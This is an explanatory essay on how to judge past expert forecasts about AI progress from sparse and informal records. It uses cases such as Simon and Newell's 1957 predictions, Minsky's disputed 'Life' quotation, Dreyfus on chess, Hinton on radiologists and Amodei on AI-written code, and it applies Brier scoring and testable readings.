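# How to judge past expert predictions about AI from sparse and informal records

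## What records of past AI predictions exist, and why are they hard to judge?

Researchers have publicly guessed how fast artificial intelligence would advance since the field began in the 1950s, and later writers have treated those guesses as evidence about the field and the people who made them. Many of the guesses concern *human-level AI*, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, although authors define it differently. Few come from organised forecasting exercises. Most survive as a sentence in a lecture or article, a remark to a journalist, an exchange on a panel, or somebody's memory of what a colleague used to think. A person's *prediction record* consists of their surviving predictions, with the date and source of each. Their *track record* is the subset whose outcomes are known, which serves as evidence of skill.

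People revisit these records partly to correct today's forecasts for past errors. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied the history of AI forecasts partly because he had heard the argument that people in the field repeatedly over-hype it, so current projections are probably too optimistic as well. Another reason is to decide whom to trust. Muehlhauser asked whether, in the 1950s and 60s, he would have believed Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field who expected rapid progress, or more skeptical figures such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Knowing how the next fifty years went, he guessed that he might well have joined the optimists after under 15 hours of study, mostly among them, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon after more than 40.

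To correct for a whole field's bias, we need a fair sample of what its members expected, including members who rarely spoke about the future. To decide whether to trust one person over another, we need both people's predictions, including the wrong ones, preferably on the same questions.

### What a scoreable forecast contains

A forecast that anyone can score without argument has an event, a date, a probability, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and a place on a complete list of the forecaster's predictions. The decision itself, under the stated rule and at the stated date, is the forecast's *resolution*. (Statisticians also use the word for one component of a forecasting score, which is a separate matter.)

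The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of this kind in 1988 and 1997, when he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and later to change their borders, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once the 25 years were up. For the nuclear question, a country counted only if it officially declared that it possessed nuclear weapons and at least one verifiable test explosion backed the declaration. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear-armed state, so under looser wording two honest judges could have disagreed about whether it had already acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues call this standard the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could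 see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means.

Fixing the list of questions in advance matters because someone who chooses afterwards which predictions to count can make a forecaster's record look as good or as bad as they like. Tetlock's forecasters each faced a fixed set of countries, most of which never came close to having nuclear weapons, so their scores included unsurprising correct answers as well as striking ones.

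The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the average of (*f* − *x*)² over all the forecasts, where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because someone who believes an event has probability *p* but states *f* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

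One small example is a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly online by a group called the AI Digest, forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Some questions concerned OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were, on a scale from low to critical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the median probability and the outcome for each, so readers can easily calculate the squared difference between the two.

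| Would the risk rating rise? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 0.60 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 0.30 | 1 | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 0.65 | 1 | 0.123 |

The average score is about 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a person would get by answering 50% to all three questions. Yet the median forecast was on the right side of 50% for two of the three. A forecaster who had answered 95%, 30% and 95% would have leaned the same way on each question and scored 0.165. If only the answers "yes, no, yes" had survived, nobody could tell the two sets of forecasts apart.

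A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year. The median forecast was 40%. Counting the question as a "no" would lower the average to 0.233, and counting it as a "yes" would raise it to 0.283. Whether the forecast does better than a coin flip therefore depends on how this one question is counted, even though the record is a good one, with fixed questions and published reasons for each resolution.

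*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and three are far too few. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not be able to tell which events will happen. For example, a forecaster who knows that 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons can be perfectly calibrated by giving each country a 12% chance, with no idea which ones will do so.

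A score needs a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast to compare it with. In Tetlock's nuclear data, the event happened in 5 of 42 cases over 25 years. A person who said "no chance" every time would have scored about 0.12 on those questions, so beating 0.25 would prove very little. The proliferation specialists beat the "no change" baseline by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, which is no real difference. The simple baselines also did worse on borders than on proliferation because the border questions were harder, so the gap between 0.097 and the proliferation specialists' 0.034 doesn't show that border specialists are poorer forecasters.

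### What is missing from informal records

Published statements are the best kind of informal record because their wording and date are certain. Some also predict a clear event. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and anyone could check in 1967 that this had not happened. He also said in that talk that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", which sets no date. He gave no probability for either claim.

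Chess was an unusually easy target because chess programs had ratings. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig could plot the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extend the line, and correctly expect a machine to pass the human champion in 1997. Most past AI forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, which has no comparable measure.

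The mathematician I. J. Good came closer than most to a full forecast. In 1959 he estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. This estimate assumed that it would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that would set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far beyond any human intellect would arrive before 2000, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good therefore has at least four forecasts on record, with different targets. Without a complete list, even a careful forecaster like him is hard to judge, because quoting only the 1978 date gives a rather different impression of him from quoting only the 1994 one.

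The wording of a press quotation is uncertain because a reporter chose it. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Journalists also tend to keep a good line and leave out the reasoning around it. A 1977 article quoted John McCarthy, another founder of the field, as expecting the necessary breakthroughs to take "five to 500 years". The remark may have been a joke about uncertainty. As a forecast, it excludes almost nothing, and no probabilities survive to show which dates McCarthy thought most likely.

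A panel transcript preserves both what people said and what they were replying to, which a quotation seldom does. But panelists are arguing, and they rarely specify the terms of their predictions. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 computer could read printed letters faster than a human if properly programmed. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had named an event and indicated some confidence but, as Pierce noticed, had not given a date.

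Later recollections have a more basic problem, which is that they were recorded after the outcome. In 2006 McCarthy said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the field's founding meeting, had disappointed him because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. This is good evidence that he had been too hopeful, but it doesn't show how many years he had expected AI to take. His memory may also have changed by then through *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember having expected it more than they did.

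Private statements usually reach the public through another person, if at all. On the 1961 panel, Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed machines could think. The chart would be very useful because it may have included people who never published an opinion, though it would contain no dates. Muehlhauser could only ask whether anyone still has a copy.

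### How little there is

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no timeline for anything like human-level AI. The famous predictions therefore come from the minority of researchers who chose to make them, and the lack of predictions from the rest is hard to interpret.

The record of predictions is thinnest for the years after the first wave of optimism about AI. According to AI Impacts (2015), a forecasting research project, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions of human-level AI. For the years between 1971 and 1992, which included a commercial boom in AI, they found three published forecasts by individuals: two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men used the same method, extending trends in computing power to the point where machines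 would match an estimate of the brain's.

The true number is higher than three. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that the search had missed, and he suspected that further reading would turn up many more. Most later writers have still had to work with what that one search found. Surveys add little, because Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists and one in 2005.

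Recent predictions are much more plentiful. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, "of varying levels of quality". They are of limited help in establishing a track record, because recent predictions about distant events usually can't be checked yet.

### Muehlhauser's study of long-range forecasts

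Long-range forecasts from other fields do little to make up for the missing AI record. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of every kind with horizons of ten years or more. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of them, judged all of these studies badly limited, and commissioned another. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

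Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One, from 1964, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two available sources gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted from age 15. Forecasters also rarely gave their confidence as a number. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a fine result if they were 50% sure of each, but a terrible one if they were 90% sure. Words such as "likely" are too ambiguous to replace a number. Muehlhauser cites a report to President Kennedy that gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance"; its writer later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

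The fourth reason was that the old exercises seldom allowed comparison with a baseline, such as a simple rule or random guessing. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster was right often only because the predictions were easy. Incentives were also a problem because in many exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked them. Very few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others, for instance by assigning methods to forecasters at random. Finally, Muehlhauser doubted how far any of this applied to his own employer's forecasts about grants, which staff wrote quickly, often in imprecise terms, and about matters with no clear history to extrapolate from.

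Evaluators can mark a true forecast as wrong if they apply a resolution rule added after it was made. The evaluators he commissioned read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the original posting of the study. A forecaster in 1975 had described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the evaluators marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years.

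None of this shows that long-range forecasting is impossible, and Muehlhauser did not claim that it does. In March 2023 he added a reference to Tetlock's 25-year results, which are the closest to the evidence he had wanted. They are encouraging about nuclear proliferation but come from only 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. The probability scale was also so coarse at the low end that 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had promised participants anonymity to spare them professional embarrassment, so the scores show how specialists did as a group but not whether to believe any particular one.

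## Did the expert really say it, and what did the rest of the passage say?

A prediction belongs in an expert's track record only if the expert made it. This is uncertain for some famous AI predictions, because the only source is a reporter whom the expert later contradicted. Even when the wording is certain, the surrounding sentences can change what the expert was predicting.

### Minsky's "three to eight years"

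The best-known doubtful quotation appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach had written an article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and the researchers trying to build thinking machines. Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself and become a genius within a few months.

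If Minsky said this, his prediction was unusually clear, with a range of dates and a list of abilities, and badly wrong. Many people assume he did. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online catalogue of failed predictions, attributes the quotation to him, gives 1978 as the predicted date and marks the case as closed. Another web page, *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net*, repeats the quotation and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

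Minsky denied it, and Muehlhauser collected three accounts of the denial. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that Minsky was upset enough to write a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier, another historian, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". All three accounts presumably come from Minsky, so they count as one source. But if Crevier is right about the timing, Minsky disowned the forecast before it had failed, since the earliest date in it was 1973.

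Another witness, Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that his team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. Yet Darrach's article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms, and pushing a ramp up to a platform so that it could climb up and shove a block off. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented the whole scene. Crevier's remark that Shakey could barely get along a straight corridor supports Raphael. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". But he worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts, so he probably couldn't have known what Minsky had told Darrach, and his evidence mainly helps us judge how far to trust Darrach's reporting.

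The article also contains errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald", but a careless reporter can still take accurate notes of a conversation. His claim that Shakey could roam the moon for months, laying planks across crevices, is more worrying. He added that someone would first have to equip and program the robot for the job. Muehlhauser still calls the claim an absurd exaggeration, and it exaggerates in the same direction as the Minsky quotation.

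The best evidence that the quotation is genuine comes from Minsky's own earlier statements. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A bold forecast in 1970 would have been consistent with these statements. But a generation is much longer than eight years, so he would have had to shorten his timetable drastically in three years. Darrach also reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which seems a modest starting point if Minsky thought a machine might handle Shakespeare and office politics in only three years.

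Minsky also had reasons to deny the quotation even if it was accurate. In the same article, he suggested that computers might one day keep people as pets. He also complained that people at the Pentagon, which according to Darrach paid for most AI research, didn't seem to understand his repeated warnings. Few scientists would want their colleagues and funders to read this. His denial is therefore weaker evidence of a misquotation than one from somebody with nothing to lose, but it is still some evidence, because people often don't complain when reporters quote them accurately.

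Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. This can't confirm the quotation, because Darrach is the source for both. A 1972 poll of computer scientists suggests that opinion was more cautious, though it doesn't show what Minsky thought. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

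Minsky's rebuttal might show whether he denied the whole conversation or only the dates, but Muehlhauser did not have a copy.

An evaluator can safely write that *Life* printed the forecast, that Minsky denied making it, and that he had published optimistic forecasts with longer horizons. Listing the forecast as Minsky's without mentioning the denial would be misleading. His 1967 statement is enough to show that he was too optimistic, because he wrote it himself. The *Life* quotation would mainly add the short timetable, which his other statements don't support.

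### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Nobody disputes that Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". On its own, the sentence sounds like a prediction that machines would replace human workers by 1980.

The sentence comes from Simon's essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the editors of a business school's anniversary volume had set Simon this question, and that he answered it by describing the economy of 1985. Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". In economic terms, he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest *comparative advantage*, including work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well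 as some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance.

Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose that in one day a machine can process 100 invoices or inspect two building sites, and a person can process ten invoices or inspect one site. The machine is better at both jobs, but the firm gives up 50 invoices for each site the machine inspects and only ten for each site the person inspects, so it should send the person to the building sites.

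So Simon could believe both that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have work. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was predicting human-level AI. Comparative advantage alone can't establish that conclusion, because it would apply even if machines outperformed people at everything. The kind of work Simon expected people to keep is better evidence, because it suggests he thought machines would still be relatively poor at handling open-ended problems and unpredictable surroundings. In another passage, which Langlois quotes, Simon wrote that one of the areas where people had kept their greatest advantage was using the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device".

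Langlois described Simon as given to "the most strident predictions" about AI, yet judged that the predictions in this essay held up remarkably well. An evaluator should therefore record two predictions. The economic one, that people would keep certain kinds of work, was roughly right. The technological one, made in the famous sentence, had clearly failed by 1980 if "any work" means what it appears to mean. Quoting only one of them would hide the mixed result.

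### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

Secondary accounts can distort a skeptic's words as easily as an optimist's. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early critique of AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that the field kept having early successes and then getting stuck. He expected digital computers to do well at simple association and at simple formal problems such as checkers, but thought everyday activities such as using natural language were entirely out of their reach. He placed chess among the complex formal problems, which he thought computers could handle "to only a small extent".

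Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess", and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one well-known program in October 1960. Both statements describe what programs had done so far. Papert (1968) discussed them in a hostile MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, under the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". By then a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess. Rheingold's popular history *Tools for Thought* called the game "much-heralded and highly symbolic".

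The game shows that Dreyfus's description of chess programs soon went out of date. It is weaker evidence against his views about their future, which were more guarded than Papert's heading suggests. He wrote that it was "not clear" how refined a program's judgement of positions would have to be for good or even mediocre play. But he went beyond describing the programs of 1965, arguing that attempts to refine programs that relied on rules of thumb would run into fundamental limits, and that the boundary of what digital computers could do was "near". Papert stated this last claim quite accurately in his preface. A hostile writer can therefore be a reliable source for some claims in a memo but not others.

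Later accounts also tend to drop the word "digital". Dreyfus thought that other kinds of machine might eventually do what digital computers could not. In his later book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he granted that people could in principle build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. So it would be wrong to report that he thought artificial intelligence impossible. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant only one programmed with the methods of the time. This is a generous reading, since Dreyfus wrote in a footnote that machines able to handle everyday activities "could not be digital computers". Which reading is right matters because later AI programs also ran on digital computers.

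Smaller details, such as dates, also get dropped or changed. Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* reprints a press account of the report. The journalist called the ten-year-old's victory the program's "latest recorded bout" without dating it, so readers could easily have taken a 1960 game for a recent one. Brey (2001) dates the report to 1964, although its cover says December 1965. The earlier date may come from an informal talk in August 1964 on which Dreyfus based the report.

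Dreyfus had himself traced similar changes in claims about how well computers played chess. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw described their program as "good in the opening" but "not yet fully debugged". According to Dreyfus, its few recorded games were poor. At a philosophy conference in 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener claimed that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven claimed that machines were "already capable of a good game".

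The histories Muehlhauser had consulted disagreed about Dreyfus, and he had suspected that the unfavourable ones were right. After reading the report, he thought that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and that many writers had badly misrepresented them. Hindsight may have made the arguments look better to him, but it matters much less to whether they were misrepresented, which anyone can check by comparing the report with what those writers said about it.

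### How to check a quotation

The first step is to find the earliest source, because later copies add no evidence and may add mistakes. Muehlhauser tried to do this for John McCarthy's remark that AI would take "five to 500 years", and found nothing earlier than 1977. In 1978 a reporter attributed the same range to McCarthy, but for domestic robots. By 1981 Minsky was quoting him as saying "four to 400 years". Muehlhauser also warned that the compilers of the main collection of AI predictions had done much of their work without the original sources, and that original and secondary sources often disagreed. He himself slightly miscopied the *Life* quotation, writing that the machine would "be able to" educate itself where Darrach wrote "begin to".

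The next step is to read the whole passage and anything it refers to. Simon's famous sentence includes the words "as I have argued earlier", so a careful reader would also find the earlier argument. The most important things to look for are conditions, definitions, and any distinction between what the writer thought possible and what they expected.

If the words come through a reporter, it helps to check the other claims in the same piece. A careless reporter who gets names wrong may still quote people faithfully, but one who invents events may also invent quotations.

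The next step is to look for independent support, ideally from someone who heard the remark or from the expert's own writing at about the same time. A second article helps only if its writer had a separate source. Agreement from an opponent is especially useful. For example, in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, a response to a later account by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, McCarthy (1986) called their history of the field "approximately correct as far as it goes", though he had no obvious reason to flatter them.

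The last check is whether the person denied the quotation and, if so, when they did, exactly what they denied, and what they stood to lose. A prompt denial is stronger evidence than one made after the prediction has failed. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that a quotation is genuine, because the person may never have seen the quotation.

### How to score a doubtful quotation

If an evaluator is still unsure after these checks whether the quotation is genuine, it is usually better to estimate the probability that it is and work out the score with and without it. Using only one of those scores would treat the quotation as certainly genuine or certainly false.

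Suppose a forecaster has nine well-documented predictions with an average Brier score of 0.20. A tenth, which failed, comes from a disputed interview, and the evaluator thinks it 40% likely to be genuine. The evaluator also has to guess how confident the forecaster was. If the guess is 90%, the failed prediction scores 0.9², or 0.81. With the quotation, the forecaster's average is (9 × 0.20 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.261. Without it, the average stays at 0.200. The expected score is therefore

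0.4 × 0.261 + 0.6 × 0.200 ≈ 0.224.

The evaluator should report the two possible scores as well as the expected one. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and there is a 40% chance that this forecaster did worse than that and a 60% chance that they did better. The 40% is a judgement, but it doesn't have to be exact here, because the expected score rises above 0.25 only if the quotation is more than about 82% likely to be genuine.

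A doubtful quotation matters much more in a short record. If the forecaster had only two documented predictions, again averaging 0.20, the score would be 0.403 with the quotation and 0.200 without it. The expected score would be about 0.281, worse than 0.25.

There may also be more than two possibilities. Raphael's complaint about quotes "out of context" suggests that an expert may have said something milder than the reporter printed. In the example with nine documented predictions, the evaluator might divide the probability like this:

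| What the forecaster said | Probability | Score for this prediction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words as printed, with 90% confidence | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.261 |
| The same forecast, with 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.189 |
| Nothing of the kind | 0.30 | none | 0.200 |

The expected score is now about 0.221, almost the same as before. The milder forecast slightly improves the forecaster's average, because 30% is a fairly good forecast for something that doesn't happen.

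Several doubtful quotations from one article need more care, because a reporter who invented one may well have invented the others. Suppose the disputed interview contains two failed predictions, each 40% likely to be genuine and each scoring 0.81. Either one would push the forecaster's average above 0.25, the score of a coin flip. The chance that at least one is genuine is 64% (1 − 0.6²) if the two are independent, but only 40% if they are either both genuine or both invented. Wrongly treating the quotations as independent barely changes the expected score, which is 0.247 instead of 0.244, but it greatly overstates the chance that the forecaster did worse than a coin flip.

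## What exactly did a vague remark predict?

Even when nobody disputes the wording of an expert's remark, it may be unclear what would have to happen for it to come true. An evaluator can write out *testable readings*, which are precise claims that the remark could have meant. Each includes an event, a threshold, a date and any conditions the speaker attached.

The remark "computers will soon translate as well as people" is vague on four points. The people could be professional translators or anyone who speaks two languages. "Soon" could mean five years or fifteen. The texts could be news reports or poems, and the languages could be any pair or only the most common ones. Two options for each point give 16 readings, but it is usually enough to check a strict one that a critic would choose and a lenient one that the speaker might offer in self-defence, as long as both are natural ways to understand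 the words. If both readings give the same verdict, the remark can be judged despite its vagueness.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon announced a famous set of AI predictions with deadlines on 14 November 1957, at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with a note that Simon had delivered it but the content was joint work. The predictions therefore belong in Allen Newell's record as well as Simon's.

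There were four predictions, all for the next ten years. A digital computer would become world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about computer programs. The deadline was November 1967. AGIRecord, an online archive of AI predictions, counts from publication and gives 1968, but the verdicts are the same for both dates.

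The chess prediction included the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition", which many later accounts omit. As AGIRecord points out, the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level, so they would have lost the world championship even if allowed to compete. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a computer could have beaten the champion than to argue that a ban would have voided the prediction. None could until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late. The world title wasn't at stake in that match, although AGIRecord describes Deep Blue as taking it. Kasparov remained champion, so on the strictest reading no computer has ever held the title.

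The difficult words in the theorem prediction are "important" and "discover". In the mid-1960s a program called SAM helped settle an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, but the result was minor and a mathematician steered the program. A much clearer case came in 1996, when William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 60 years.

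When Simon spoke, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to write a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. So his prediction about music depended on whether critics approved, and he didn't say how many had to. In psychology, many researchers did come to describe thinking as information processing. Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology* compared studying the mind to working out a computer's program. But few theories were programs, and researchers in large parts of the field didn't use the comparison.

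| Prediction for 1967 | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer holds the world title: false | A computer can beat the champion: false |
| Theorem | A computer finds and proves, unaided, a theorem that mathematicians think important: false | A program contributes to a new result with human help: arguably true |
| Music | Critics in general admire a computer's composition: false | At least one critic does: possibly true |
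| Psychology | More than half of all theories are programs or statements about programs: false | Leading theories of thinking treat it as information processing: arguably true |

An evaluator could therefore report anything from no successes to three out of four, but the lenient readings are not equally reasonable. The lenient reading of the psychology prediction ignores the word "most", and that of the theorem prediction ignores "important", so neither is a natural way to understand what Simon said. The lenient reading of the music prediction is more reasonable, but somebody would have to find the favourable review. The chess prediction clearly failed, the theorem and psychology predictions failed on a natural reading, and the music prediction is too vague to settle without more evidence.

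Simon's broader claim about what machines would do "in a visible future" is harder to score, because it can never be proved wrong unless the evaluator supplies a date. Muehlhauser used the ten-year predictions beside it as a guide and took Simon to be hopeful about the next few decades, and on that reading the prediction failed. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concluded more loosely that the world was "still some distance" from what Simon and Newell had predicted.

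Misdating a remark also shifts its deadline. A recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page keeps the condition about the rules but puts the speech in 1956, which would make the chess prediction due a year early. A one-year error doesn't matter for a prediction that missed by 30 years, but it could reverse the verdict on one with a deadline of a few months.

### Hinton on training radiologists

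On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, spoke on a panel at a Creative Destruction Lab conference in Toronto. He said that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, has posted the video, so the remark itself is not in doubt. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he also said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten years".

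Later accounts often leave out the ten years. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years. Omitting the ten years and extending the claim to everything radiologists do both make the prediction easier to refute. The five-year limit expired in October 2021, and the ten-year limit expires on 27 October 2026.

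Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Whether the advice was good depends on how well a program reads images, but also on how many scans doctors order, what else radiologists do, and what regulators and insurers allow. The advice still implies a prediction, since it would be bad advice if hospitals kept needing new radiologists.

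The remark has at least three testable readings, and they lead to different verdicts:

- *Deep learning reads some kinds of scan more accurately than radiologists.* This was arguably true by 2021. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms.
- *Deep learning reads nearly all scans without a radiologist.* This was false in 2021. Even in 2025, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes, most models looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work.
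- *Hospitals no longer need to train radiologists.* This was false in 2021 and still false in 2025. American programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology residency positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Vacancy rates were at record highs, and the average income was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015.

The workforce figures bear mainly on the need for training, though people often cite them as refuting the whole remark. They don't show who reads a scan better. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and doctors then order twice as many, the number of radiologists stays the same however good the software is. Hinton gave this explanation in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He added that he had known too little about the job because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans.

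Hinton had already clarified the remark in May 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* gives much the same account, from the same interview. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a session in which he said he had underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives 2031.

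Hinton's clarification is a good reason to take the narrower readings seriously, but not to discard the one about training, which follows directly from his advice. He gave the clarification after the five-year deadline, when he knew which reading had turned out most accurate, and hindsight bias could have affected his memory of what he meant. But in 2016 he did compare deep learning with radiologists at something it could "do better", and his story about the former student explains why he might have equated the job with reading images. The clarification doesn't make the five-year date right, since he told his interviewer in 2026 that he was "way early" even about reading scans.

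In the same interview he recalled the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He probably said it more than once. In a magazine profile copied to an AuntMinnie forum, he repeats the prediction, again giving ten years, and mentions that he had said it at a hospital, where "it did not go down too well". An evaluator should count these as one prediction with several sources, since counting every repetition would make a single mistake look like a pattern.

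Listeners interpreted Hinton's remark differently. A second-year resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton had predicted the radiologist's job would be obsolete by then. A participant in an online discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, more carefully proposed that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements for a trained physician. This reading uses the longer of Hinton's time limits, allows for regulation, and has a date that was still in the future. Its weakness is the threshold of complete replacement. Another participant replied that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which a program could be far from doing even if it read every scan perfectly.

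### Amodei on who would write the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prediction that turned out to be ambiguous even though it had a number and a date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

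He was answering a question about jobs, and he immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, make the design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected this division of work to make people more productive as long as AI did some parts badly, though he thought AI would eventually do those parts too. Anyone who thought he was predicting that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs within six months had ignored most of his answer.

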